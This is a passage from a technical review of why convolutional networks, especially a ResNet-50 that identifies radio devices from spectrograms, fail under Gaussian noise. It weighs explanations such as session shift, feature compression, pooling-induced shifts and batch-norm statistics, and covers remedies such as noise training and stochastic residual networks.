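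After 200 passes through the training data with 10 times the noise, the network reached 92.4% accuracy on other data from its training session and 56.8% on data from the later session. Noise can't explain this difference of 36 percentage points, because the network had trained with noise and the added noise was equally strong in both tests. Chance can't explain it either, because about 12 seconds of test data per device gives some 3,300 test spectra, which limits the margin of error to roughly 2 points.

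Sheets and colleagues concluded that either the devices or the background had changed between sessions. They trained the network for another 100 passes with about one in 30 of the available segments from the later session, and accuracy on that session rose to 85.5%. The later data therefore still contained the information needed to identify the devices, but the network had not learned which features stay the same over time.

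Part of the lost accuracy could be avoided even without new recordings, by fading each stretch of samples in and out. Also with 10 times the noise, accuracy was 56.5% when each stretch started and ended abruptly, and 67.9% with a window that faded at both ends. It dropped back to 58.8% with the strongest fading tested, which blurs neighbouring frequencies together.

The paper's abstract reports more than 90% accuracy in very poor conditions, but that figure matches only the test within one session. With 15 times the noise, the network reached 73.2%, more than the 56.8% it reached on the later session with weaker noise. Its longer training for the noisier test, 1,000 passes instead of 200, may be the reason, but Sheets and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

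Nobody has shown that session features caused the collapse of Jha and colleagues' ResNet-50. Their experiment added noise but did not separate the sessions, and Sheets and colleagues trained all their networks with noise. The stochastic residual network's result is also evidence against session features as the only cause, because that network withstood the noise even though it presumably learned from the same recordings with the same split.

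Session features could still have contributed if the ordinary network relied on faint ones that noise easily hides. But a network can tolerate strong noise and still fail in a new session, as Sheets and colleagues' network did. These are separate weaknesses, and a test on clean data from the training session can miss both.

### The feature-compression account

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) at the University of Iowa developed a mathematical account of how relying on too few features makes a classifier fragile. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* starts from the observation that a good classifier has to discard most of its input. A speech recogniser, for example, should ignore the speaker's accent, pitch and loudness.

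They modelled this as compressing N input values to a much smaller number, M. For random linear compression, they proved that an attack needs to be only about √(M/N) times as long as one against a classifier that uses the whole input. If M is 1% of N, the attack can be about a tenth as long.

The simplest case in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is a linear network trained on d points. Each point is a list of d random values and has its own class. For every training point, the network outputs 1 for that point's class and 0 for all the others.

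Any two of these points are at least about √(2d) apart. A classifier that uses the label of the nearest training point therefore withstands any change shorter than half that distance, which is about 274 for d = 150,528. Gao and colleagues proved that a change of some constant length is enough to fool the linear network, however large d is.

The output for one class has to be 0 at the d − 1 other points, so it can depend only on an input's component along the single direction perpendicular to all of them. With d = 150,528, a point is about 388 units from the origin, but its component along that direction is typically only about 1 unit. An attacker only has to cancel this component and make a similarly small change in favour of another class.

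This result depends on having as many points as dimensions. With half as many random points, each point would have a component of length about √(d/2) perpendicular to the others, and a network could use all of it. The device network trained on 30,240 images of 150,528 values each, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Another theorem, also for linear networks, gives a similar result for two classes with 2^d points in total. For networks with nonlinear layers, Gao and colleagues analyse small changes around a point by comparing the direction in which the network's scores change fastest with the direction to the nearest example of another class. If the angle between them is θ and the scores change at a fairly constant rate, an attack can fool the network with a change only about |cos θ| times as long as the one needed to fool the best possible classifier.

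The experiments partly confirm this. In small nonlinear networks with 12 inputs, the average ratio was about 0.33, or about a third of the best possible resistance to attacks. Gao and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet network until it labelled four photographs of English springers as Afghan hounds. The length of each attack was 6% to 7% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound photograph, within the 3% to 8% that the theory predicted. Half that distance is only a stand-in for the limit of an ideal classifier, which nobody knows for real photographs.

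The University of Iowa (2026) announced the paper's acceptance at the ICLR machine-learning conference and presented the work as mathematical evidence for why even the most advanced AI systems are easy to trick. The paper proves that compression causes fragility in the models it studies. Its title makes the broader claim that compression is "the root cause", but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to extend the analysis to more general data, architectures and training methods.

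### From attacks to random noise

The theorems of Gao and colleagues are about attacks, and their experiments don't measure random noise. The 100-pixel problem shows how the account extends to random noise. An attack has to move one pixel by 0.2 to fool the single-pixel classifier, but it has to move all 100 pixels by 0.2 to fool the averaging classifier, which is a change of length 0.2 × √100 = 2. Both classifiers have flat boundaries, so the noise level that causes 1% errors in each is the length of the smallest successful attack on it divided by 2.33.

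| | Single pixel | Average of 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest attack | 0.2 | 2 |
| σ that causes 1% errors | 0.086 | 0.86 |
| Typical length of that noise | 0.86 | 8.6 |

Using one pixel instead of 100 reduces the tolerance to both attacks and random noise by a factor of √100 = 10. Gao and colleagues make the same comparison, estimating that the best classifier tolerates attacks of length proportional to √d and random noise of length proportional to d. The network tolerates attacks of constant length and random noise of length proportional to √d, so it is worse by a factor of √d in both cases.

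This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' claim that a compressed classifier can retain its robustness to random noise, because they mean that it withstands random disturbances that are much longer than the shortest attack. The single-pixel classifier meets that standard, since it correctly classifies 99% of images with noise more than four times as long as its shortest attack. But it still tolerates only a tenth as much noise as the averaging classifier.

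Feature compression could therefore explain some of the device network's errors. It fits the attribution maps, in which the network's decisions seemed to depend on scattered pixels rather than whole frequency bands. But the theory only compares a network with the best possible classifier and doesn't predict the noise level at which the network will fail. If the best classifier tolerated extremely strong noise, a network could be a hundred times worse and still work well at σ = 0.5. Nobody has measured how much the device network compresses its input.

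The account also doesn't explain why the network gave nearly all the noisy images the same label. That can't happen in a linear classifier, however few features it uses. Compression might have made the network sensitive to noise, but something else must have pushed its errors towards one class.

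## What do the layers do to noise, and are residual connections to blame?

Gaussian noise has a mean of zero, but the layers of a ResNet can turn it into a shift that moves the same internal values in the same direction in every image. Such a shift could have pushed the device network's errors towards a single label. Skip connections, which carry a block's input around its layers, pass the shift on, but other layers create it. Most of the experiments are evidence against blaming the skip connections.

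### From random noise to a steady shift

A convolution only weighs and adds its inputs, so noise with a mean of zero still has a mean of zero afterwards. The convolution multiplies the noise's standard deviation by √(Σw²), where w stands for the weights in its grid. A 3 × 3 averaging grid, with every weight equal to 1/9, reduces the standard deviation to a third. A 3 × 3 grid that detects vertical edges, with weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row, multiplies it by √6, or about 2.4.

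The rectifier then replaces negative values with zero. If the clean value at some position is zero and the noise there has a standard deviation of s, the rectifier removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half, so the mean rises from 0 to s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The rise shrinks as the clean value gets farther from zero, to 0.083s at a distance of s on either side and 0.008s at 2s.

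The rise is never negative, so a noise pattern and its opposite can together push a score in one direction. In a linear classifier their effects cancel, so the classifier can't give the same wrong label to more than half of an image's noisy copies.

In a ResNet-50, max pooling comes next and keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 patch. The largest of nine independent noise values is usually well above zero. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, calculated that its mean is 1.485s and confirmed this with 200,000 simulated patches. The rectifier hardly changes this figure, because all nine values are negative in only one of every 512 patches on average. In a real network the shift is probably smaller, since neighbouring values come from overlapping parts of the image and share some noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the mean would be 1.05s.

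Noise raises the output of max pooling most in flat areas. In a nine-value patch of pure background, the maximum rises by about 1.5s on average. If one value in the patch is 4s above the other eight, it nearly always remains the largest, so the average output hardly changes. The contrast between a bright line and its background therefore shrinks from 4s to about 2.5s.

Near the end of the network, average pooling replaces the 7 × 7 remaining positions in each channel (one of the parallel images that a layer produces) with their mean. This reduces independent noise by a factor of 7, but not a shift that all 49 positions share. The final layer multiplies the shifted means by its weights, so the shift raises some logits and lowers others.

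The device network ended training with a score of about 0.95 for the correct class. If the other 17 classes share the remaining 0.05 equally, the correct logit leads each of them by ln(0.95 × 17/0.05), or about 5.8. A shift of roughly this size toward class 17 would give a typical image the label 17, whichever device it came from.

This account could also explain why the most common wrong label changed as the noise grew. Where the clean value is zero, the rectifier's shift grows in proportion to s. Where the clean value is −1, doubling s from 0.5 to 1 increases the shift about 20 times, from 0.004 to 0.083. Different channels therefore start to shift at different noise levels, so the logit that gains most can change. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has recorded the values inside the device network.

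### Re-estimating the averages

Batch normalization doesn't remove a shared shift, because the stored mean it subtracts comes from clean images. Engineers can correct this by running the network on noisy images and computing new means and standard deviations. The procedure needs no labels and changes no weights, so any accuracy it restores had been lost because of the outdated statistics.

*FORGE* (2026), a method for adapting networks on microcontrollers, includes an explanation of why this works. Suppose a disturbance turns every value v in a channel into av + b, with a positive. The mean changes from μ to aμ + b, and the standard deviation changes from s to as. Normalizing with the new values gives

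(av + b − (aμ + b)) / (as) = (v − μ) / s,

which is exactly the result for the clean image. Gaussian noise fits this description only partly. New averages can cancel a shift or a stretch of the whole channel, but they can't remove random differences between neighbouring positions.

In experiments with photographs, new averages recovered between a quarter and a third of the accuracy lost to corruption. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found that about 32 images are enough to compute useful averages. On ImageNet-C, they raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 39.2% to 48.7%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports 50.7% for the same kind of network, which labels about 76% of clean photographs correctly.

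Accuracy rose less, from 50.4% to 58.0%, for a ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues had trained on deliberately harmful noise. The gain may have been smaller because this model's stored averages already came partly from noisy images.

The effect can be larger on small photographs. In *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026), a 28-layer ResNet's accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images was 56% with its stored averages and 79% with averages from the test data. Adjusting each normalization layer's learned scale and shift as well added only three more points. These figures, like those for ImageNet-C, are averages over 15 kinds of damage, so the share of the accuracy loss that comes from outdated averages could differ for Gaussian noise alone.

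Early versions of the method needed a batch of test images at once. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, calls that an unrealistic assumption and describes methods that update a running average one image at a time. *FORGE* also uses running averages. On a 20-layer ResNet in heavy Gaussian noise, it measured one source of error in them, the variation between batch means. With batches of 64 images, the running estimate of the variance was about 0.1% too low. With single images it was about 8% too low, which makes the normalized values about 5% too large.

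Discarding the stored averages completely may not be best. *SPeaR* (2026), another adaptation method, mixes stored and new averages. An equal mix gave the lowest error at every batch size tested, from 4 to 256 images. The best mix didn't shift towards the new averages as the batches grew, so the small number of images behind those averages is probably not their only problem.

Nobody appears to have re-estimated the averages of the device network, which would test the shift hypothesis without retraining. The noisy images would have to come from all 18 devices. If they all came from a router, the new averages would include the router's own lines, and subtracting them would remove part of the evidence for the correct label. A monitor that watches a single device would always have this problem. *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise* (2025) applies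 the method to a similar case, a ResNet-50 that classifies audio with background sounds.

### How noise grows along the skip connections

The usual argument against skip connections is that noise can build up along them. Suppose any change in a block's input changes the correction it adds to that input by at most 0.3 times as much. The block's output can then change by up to 1.3 times as much as its input. Over the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, the noise can grow by a factor of up to 1.3¹⁶, or about 66.

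Random noise would have to line up with the correction in every block to grow that much. If the noise and the correction are uncorrelated, their variances add, and each block multiplies the variance by 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. After 16 blocks, the standard deviation has grown by a factor of √(1.09¹⁶), or about 2.

A steady shift can grow faster than random noise. If each of the 16 blocks adds a shift of the same size in the same direction, the total is 16 times one shift, whereas independent random contributions of that size would add up to only about 4 times one of them. Skip connections could therefore make the rectifier's shift worse, although batch normalization with up-to-date averages would remove much of the shift each block adds.

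Noise growth alone doesn't reduce accuracy, because the differences between classes pass through the same layers and may grow too. Noise does harm when it grows more than those differences. A skip connection can preserve some of the noise that a plain layer would remove. For example, suppose a layer averages 3 × 3 neighbouring values in a flat area of an image with independent noise. In a plain network, the signal keeps its strength and the noise drops to 0.33 of its original level. In a residual block that adds this average to its input, the signal doubles and the noise grows by a factor of 1.15, so the noise relative to the signal is 0.58 of its original level.

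A residual block could match the plain layer by learning the average minus the input as its correction, since adding the input back would leave only the average. Training on clean images does little to encourage this correction, because there is no noise to remove. This is a disadvantage of skip connections, but its size depends on what the blocks learn.

### A residual network as a differential equation

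Mathematicians study the build-up of disturbances by treating a residual network as a differential equation. If τ is a small step size, the block

x(i+1) = x(i) + τR(x(i))

is one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve dx/dt = R(x, t) on a computer. Depth plays the role of time, and the noisy and clean versions of an image are two starting points. The equation is stable if paths that start close together stay close together.

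Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants*, extended this picture to the original design, in which a rectifier follows each addition. The rectifier acts as a wall that stops any value from going below zero. They proved that the distance between two paths x and y satisfies

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ |x(0) − y(0)| × exp(∫ ‖A₁‖ ‖A₂‖ ds),

where A₁ and A₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers in the correction, ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, and the integral runs from 0 to t. With 16 blocks and a product of 0.3 in each, the bound is e^4.8, or about 122. It is larger than 66 because the equation compounds the growth continuously instead of once per block.

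The bound permits exponential growth but doesn't show that it happens. In a standard ResNet without batch normalization, Zhang and Schaeffer saw the internal values grow tenfold about every three or four blocks. With batch normalization, the values grew much more slowly. They measured the size of the internal values, not the distance between clean and noisy ones.

The same theory leads to a residual network whose blocks can't amplify a disturbance. Each block's correction is −Aᵀ max(0, Ax + b), where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, so the two layers share one set of weights. With a single positive number x, a weight a and b = 0, the sum of input and correction is (1 − a²)x. The distance between two such numbers can't grow if a² is at most 2. Zhang and Schaeffer proved the general version for any number of blocks, provided ‖A‖ is at most √2 in each.

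Despite this protection, accuracy fell sharply under noise. The network was trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested with added Gaussian noise of σ = 0.02 and 0.05, though the pixel scale isn't stated. A 38-layer version scored 89.0% on clean images, 85.7% at the lower noise level and 59.9% at the higher one. Noise with σ = 0.05 on a 32 × 32 colour image has a length of about 2.8. A guarantee that this length won't grow does little to prevent errors if a much smaller change can move the image into a wrong class.

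Extra depth did no harm either. An 11-layer version did better than the shallower one both on clean images (87.7%) and at σ = 0.05 (52.4%). If noise building up from block to block were the main problem, adding blocks should have made the results worse. Zhang and Schaeffer didn't test a standard ResNet on noisy images, so their results don't show whether the new design handles noise better.

### The same network with and without skip connections

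The most direct test of whether residual connections are to blame is to remove them and leave everything else unchanged. Gai and Zhang (2021) did this in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, using networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. As they increased the noise, whether Gaussian or adversarial, the residual network lost accuracy more slowly than the plain one. Its internal values just before the output also changed less, relative to their size.

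They explain the result by the route that an image takes through the network. Each block moves the image's internal representation, and in a residual network with well-chosen weights these moves follow nearly a straight line. In a plain network they zigzag. If the network also moves the images as economically as possible, two images that start a distance p apart and end a distance q apart never come closer than

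pq / √(p² + q²).

For p = 3 and q = 4, the minimum distance is 2.4. Images of different classes therefore stay apart as they pass through the layers, and noise is less likely to mix them up. The theorem applies to clean images in an ideal network and doesn't limit how much the blocks amplify noise.

In the tests on CIFAR-100, residual networks were also between 7.5 and 34 percentage points more accurate than plain ones on clean images, depending on the training settings. Their greater robustness may therefore partly come from better training, which skip connections make easier. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the idea that skip connections make a network fragile. So is the fact that a residual network outperformed an Inception-type network on noisy radio pulses, although those two designs differ in more than their skip connections.

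### Larger filters and smaller images

Kim and colleagues looked for the design choices that most affect accuracy under noise. They tested 1,174 trained networks from the public library timm on ImageNet photographs with and without Gaussian noise. The noise level varied between 0.2 and 0.44 of the full pixel range. They ranked the networks by accuracy in both tests and compared pairs that differed in one respect.

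Many of these networks were vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and relate them to one another with attention layers. The patch size corresponds to the size of the stem kernel, the grid of weights in a convolutional network's first layer. Kim and colleagues concluded that larger stem kernels and smaller input images make a network more robust.

Their first theorem is that if a k × k stem kernel suppresses fine detail, as an averaging filter does, the noise power left in each output pixel is at most C/k², where C doesn't depend on k. Doubling the kernel's width cuts this bound to a quarter, and the corresponding bound on the noise's standard deviation to half. In simulations with plain averaging, a 4 × 4 kernel left 6.25% of the noise power and a 32 × 32 kernel left 0.1%.

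A second theorem gives the same rule for shrinking an image after smoothing it. Going from 384 to 224 pixels on a side leaves about 34% of the noise power in each pixel.

The theorems cover only the noise, but a filter can weaken the signal too. If a line in a spectrogram is one pixel high, a k × k average reduces both its contrast and the noise by a factor of k, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A filter one pixel high and k pixels long would keep the line's full contrast and reduce the noise by a factor of √k. Learned kernels also don't have to average, and one that detects edges doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

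The evidence from the trained networks is stronger for image size than for kernel size. The main table has 12 pairs of transformers that differ only in image size. Larger images gave better clean accuracy in all 12 pairs, but smaller images gave better accuracy in noise in nine of them. In one pair, accuracy in noise was 60.9% with 224-pixel images and 54.9% with 384-pixel images.

In all seven pairs in the table that differ only in having 16-pixel or 32-pixel patches, the network with smaller patches was more accurate in noise. The changes in rank are misleading here. One transformer climbed 506 places in the rankings with 32-pixel patches and 375 with 16-pixel patches, but the version with larger patches started near the bottom, at 74.9% on clean images, and scored 58.4% in noise. The version with smaller patches fell from 79.2% to 62.2%, so it lost about as much and remained more accurate.

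Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch with different kernel and image sizes, and found that larger kernels and smaller images improved accuracy under noise. Large kernels may therefore help ResNets, even though the benefit isn't clear in the transformers.

### Average pooling instead of max pooling

Kim and colleagues proved that average pooling over k values leaves the mean unchanged and divides the noise variance, s², by k. Max pooling raises the mean, as described above. For nine values in a flat area, the mean squared error is 0.11s² with average pooling and 2.56s² with max pooling, about 23 times as large.

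They then trained ResNet-50 networks on clean images from five datasets, changing only the pooling step near the input. Besides average and max pooling, they tried nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps the value at one fixed position in each patch. The test noise ranged from 0.1 to 0.22 of the pixel range. The table shows accuracy on noisy test images, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | Max pooling | Nearest-neighbour pooling | Average pooling |
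|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |

Average pooling was best on all five, although the difference for birds is smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage wasn't apparent from clean accuracy. In a related version of ResNet-50, average and max pooling reached 69.6% and 68.8% accuracy on clean aircraft images, but 44.8% and 31.5% on noisy ones.

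Nearest-neighbour pooling doesn't raise the mean, yet it did about as badly as max pooling on four of the five datasets. Average pooling therefore seems to help mostly by reducing random noise rather than by avoiding max pooling's shift. This is some evidence against the shift as a general explanation for lost accuracy, but photographs are less uniform than spectrograms, and the published figures don't show these networks giving every input the same label.

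The position of the pooling step also matters. When Kim and colleagues used average pooling throughout the network, accuracy on noisy aircraft images was 42.3%, no better than when they used it only near the input.

Other small changes had even larger effects. Four published variants of ResNet-50 scored 30.4%, 29.9%, 26.1% and 5.5% on the noisy aircraft images. Kim and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to average pooling in the later layers of the two best variants. That can't explain the gap between 26.1% and 5.5%, because neither of those variants uses it. They differ in the number of channels in their first layers, and the one with more channels did worse. All four networks have skip connections, so these alone can't determine how accurate a network is on noisy images.

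### Vision transformers and training recipes

Vision transformers often do better than ResNets in noise. Athreya and Rosen (2025) tested the transformer ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 in *HOLE*, which presents a method for visualizing how a network groups its inputs. Gaussian noise lowered the transformer's accuracy from 96.0% to 91.5%, and replacing 10% of the pixels with black or white lowered it to 62.0%. Both kinds of noise mixed up the classes much more severely in the internal layers of a ResNet-50, which had 89.5% accuracy without noise.

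This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The transformer had 86 million weights and the ResNet-50 had 26 million. Athreya and Rosen also trained them with different settings, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for the transformer and 15,000 for the ResNet-50. Before that, the transformer had learned from a very large collection of photographs.

Newer transformers can tolerate much heavier noise. In tests by Kim and colleagues, noise reduced the ImageNet accuracy of one transformer, SO150M, only from 86.7% to 77.5%. Rusak and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 29% accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, most of which was weaker than the noise in Kim and colleagues' tests.

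But transformers also have skip connections around every attention layer and every feed-forward layer, as Gai and Zhang point out. They differ from a ResNet-50 in other ways that matter for noise. They usually have no max pooling, and they use layer normalization, which computes its mean and standard deviation from the current image and so has no stored averages that could become outdated.

The training recipe can matter as much as the architecture. Kim and colleagues tested five versions of ViT-B/16 with the same patch and image sizes but different training data or methods. Their accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 74.5% on noisy images, but only from 79.2% to 85.1% on clean ones.

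Even the constants that normalize the input can affect accuracy under noise. Transformers trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions, usually divide pixel values by about 0.27, while many others divide by 0.5. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP transformer on photographs of pets with each set of constants. Its accuracy under noise was 54.0% with the smaller divisors and 75.6% with the larger ones.

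The proposed explanation is that a bound on the worst possible change in the output is up to 1.91 times as large with the smaller divisors. But a smaller divisor enlarges the image and the noise equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The bound would explain the result only if the rest of the network were equally sensitive in both cases. Fine-tuning may instead have led to different weights, since clean accuracy also changed, from 90.5% to 92.8%.

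### What this means for the device network

In the 18-device experiment, the stochastic residual network kept an F1-score of 0.93, although it also has skip connections, which add each block's input to the block's correction. Skip connections therefore don't make a collapse inevitable on this data. They could still have contributed to the ordinary ResNet-50's collapse, for example by carrying a shift from the first pooling step to the last layers.

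Jha and colleagues didn't test a plain network, a ResNet-50 with average pooling, or a ResNet-50 with re-estimated averages. Among the possible causes inside the network, outdated averages most plausibly explain why predictions concentrate on one label, because they let a shared shift reach the final layer. The general loss of accuracy is more likely due to poor averaging of noise near the input. The two causes can act together, and neither requires a skip connection.

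## What makes a classifier withstand noise, and what does it cost?

The simplest remedy for a network that fails in noise is noise training, which adds random noise to the training examples. Other remedies put noise inside the network, change how its blocks compute their output, or clean the input first. Changes to pooling, first-layer filters and batch normalization can also help. Applying a Fourier transform to a noisy signal before it reaches the network concentrates the signal's steady tones.

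### Noise training step by step

Noise training adds two steps to ordinary training. For each batch of examples, the software

1. picks a noise level σ, often at random between zero and an upper limit,
2. draws new Gaussian noise for every pixel and adds it to the images,
3. computes the loss with the original labels, and
4. adjusts the weights as usual.

The noise is new each time, so the network can't memorise it and can lower its loss only by using features that the noise leaves mostly intact.

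A linear classifier with a squared loss shows why this favours averaging. If the weights are w, the clean image is x and the correct output is y, the average loss over the noise is

(y − Σwx)² + σ²Σw².

The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second comes from the noise and penalises large weights. In the 100-pixel problem, every pixel is 0.2 above mid-grey for class A and 0.2 below it for class B. A classifier that uses one pixel needs a weight of 5 to output 1 for class A, so Σw² is 25. A classifier that uses all 100 pixels needs a weight of 0.05 for each, so Σw² is 0.25. At σ = 0.5, the penalty is 6.25 for the one-pixel classifier and 0.06 for the 100-pixel classifier.

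The best amount of training noise depends on how noisy the images will be in use. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from almost nothing*, replaced a share of the pixels in MNIST digits with random values, and varied this share separately for training and test images. Accuracy was highest when the two shares were about equal. Replacing about 65% of the training pixels gave the highest average accuracy over all levels of test noise, so they suggest that level when the test noise is unknown. They used small fully connected networks, and the best level for a residual network could be quite different.

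### Gains and losses on photographs

In 2019, Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs with added noise of up to σ = 0.4. The table shows its accuracy on several types of ImageNet-C corruption, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Damage | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Shot noise (stronger in bright areas) | 38.7% | 67.5% |
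| Impulse noise (random extreme pixels) | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The benefit carried over almost fully to two kinds of noise not used in training. Accuracy on clean photographs fell slightly, from 75.9% to 74.2%. Doubling the training noise to σ = 0.8 lowered it to 72.4%.

Fog and low contrast both shrink the differences between pixels. A network trained with noise has probably learned to ignore small differences, because in its training images they were mostly noise. At the lowest contrast tested, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 2.8%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

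Too much training noise can cancel the overall benefit. Ford and colleagues also trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the small-image version of the same benchmark. Its average accuracy was 76.3% with ordinary training, 81.2% with training noise of up to σ = 0.1, and 74.7% with up to σ = 0.4. On low-contrast images, its accuracy was 92.2%, 58.9% and 41.5%, respectively.

Even a small change to the noise can undo much of the gain from noise training. The public ImageNet-C files are JPEG images, and the compression alters the noise in a way that people can hardly see. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained Inception network was 57% accurate when Ford and colleagues added the noise directly, but only 10% on the compressed files. Averaged over the five noise levels, compression reduced the advantage of noise training from 27 percentage points to less than 4.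 The network had apparently learned to handle noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, but compression makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated.

Training with noise also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on test photographs with the same level of noise. At σ = 0.15, the wide residual network labelled 99.9% of noisy training photographs correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test photographs. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. The noise was new each time, so the network can't have memorised it. It must have learned the 50,000 training photographs well enough to recognise them under new noise, which doesn't help it classify photographs it wasn't trained on.

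The same could happen with the device recordings. If the test images come from the same recordings as the training images, a noise-trained network's score would overstate how well it handles noise in new recordings.

### A small share of noisy images

Not every training image has to be noisy. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the share with added noise from 0% to 100%. They trained ten networks for each setting and tested them on clean images and on images with the same kind and level of noise as in training.

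With Gaussian noise, accuracy on noisy images rose substantially when only 5% of the training images were noisy, and levelled off when about 10% were. With salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels, accuracy rose from about 25% with clean training to about 91% when 10% to 20% of the training images were noisy. Accuracy on clean images fell only from about 92% to 91%, even when a larger share of the training images was noisy.

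Clean accuracy stayed nearly stable when the training images had Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, but it declined with σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, especially when many of the images were noisy. Adding noise to a small share of the images therefore seems to give most of the robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

A likely reason is that the network soon learns the clean images, and an example's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to 1 minus the score of the correct class. Suppose the correct class has a score of 0.99 on a typical clean image and 0.3 on a noisy one. If 10% of the images are noisy, they contribute 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, while the clean images contribute 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The noisy images then account for almost 90% of the total influence.

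Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues didn't test their networks on kinds of noise absent from training, so the study shows how little noisy data a network needs when engineers already know what noise to expect.

### Noise between the blocks

A stochastic residual network adds noise to its internal values instead of its input. An ordinary residual network approximates a differential equation, and the stochastic version approximates a stochastic differential equation,

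dX = G(X, t) dt + σ(X, t) dB.

Here G is the correction per unit of time, and σ is the strength of the network's own noise, not the noise level of the input. B is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a period τ comes from a bell curve with mean zero and variance τ. In steps of length τ, the equation becomes

x(i+1) = x(i) + τG(x(i)) + σ√τ z(i),

where z(i) is a list of new random values with a standard deviation of 1. With 16 blocks and τ = 1/16, each block adds noise with a standard deviation of σ/4. After all 16 blocks, the total is σ if the corrections neither amplify nor dampen it.

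During training, this noise acts much like noise training, since the later blocks have to produce the correct label from disturbed values. Internal noise can also make the equation itself more stable if it is proportional to the values it disturbs. The equation dX = aX dt + bX dB has the solution

X(t) = X(0) exp((a − b²/2)t + bB(t)),

and the gap between two paths with the same noise follows the same formula. For a = 0.3 and b = 0, the gap grows 122-fold by t = 16. For b = 1, its median shrinks to 4% of the original. But the differences between classes would shrink just as much in this example, so stability alone doesn't improve accuracy. If the strength of the noise doesn't depend on X, the noise cancels out of the gap and has no stabilising effect at all.

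*Neural SDE* (2019) introduced a network of this type to stabilise the predictions of neural differential equations, and concluded that the injected noise improves robustness to adversarial and non-adversarial noise. The stochastic network in the 18-device study comes from *On Smoother Attributions using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations*, in which Jha, Ewetz and colleagues proposed it to make attribution maps less noisy.

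### The stochastic network on the 18 devices

Jha and colleagues tested both networks on clean spectrograms. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an F1-score of 1.00 in every class, while the stochastic network had an accuracy of 0.94, mislabelling roughly 800 of the 12,960 test images. The stochastic network's mean F1-score was 0.93 at each of σ = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5.

The errors were concentrated in six of the 18 classes, which had F1-scores between 0.80 and 0.86 on clean images. One other class scored 0.94, and the remaining eleven scored at least 0.97. No class's score varied by more than 0.03 across the clean test and the three noisy ones.

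These steady scores are surprising because the same range of noise cut the ordinary network's score from perfect to almost zero. Stronger noise normally causes at least some extra errors, particularly in classes that a network already confuses. The steady scores could have several explanations.

The network's own noise may be so strong that the added noise makes little difference. The variances of independent noise sources add, so if the internal noise has the same effect as input noise with a standard deviation of 2, adding noise with σ = 0.5 raises the total to only √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.06, an increase of 3%. Such strong internal noise could also explain the errors on clean images, since it would be present even when no noise is added to the input.

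Alternatively, the network may average over whole frequency bands, as its attribution maps suggest. This would leave too little noise to matter if the bands differ clearly between devices. The six weak classes could then be devices whose bands are nearly alike, which the network would confuse even without noise.

The two networks may also have received noise on different scales, for example because one program added it before normalization and the other added it afterwards. To help separate these explanations, one could test the stochastic network with its internal noise switched off and raise the input noise until it fails.

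### The missing comparison

Jha and colleagues don't report a score for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on noisy spectrograms, so we can't tell whether the stochastic network succeeded because of its design. They also don't describe how they trained the stochastic network or how strong its internal noise was.

Noise training alone would probably have prevented most of the collapse. It more than doubled the accuracy of Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 on photographs with Gaussian noise. Sheets and colleagues trained a residual network with noise, and it identified the same 18 devices with 92.4% accuracy within one session, in noise ten times as strong as the signal. That noise entered before the Fourier transform, so the result isn't directly comparable with the stochastic network's 0.93, but it shows that an ordinary residual network can handle noisy versions of this task.

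If a noise-trained ResNet-50 also scored 0.93 or more at σ = 0.5, the noise between the blocks would be unnecessary for accuracy. It might still have other benefits, such as clearer attribution maps.

### Noise shaped like the disturbance

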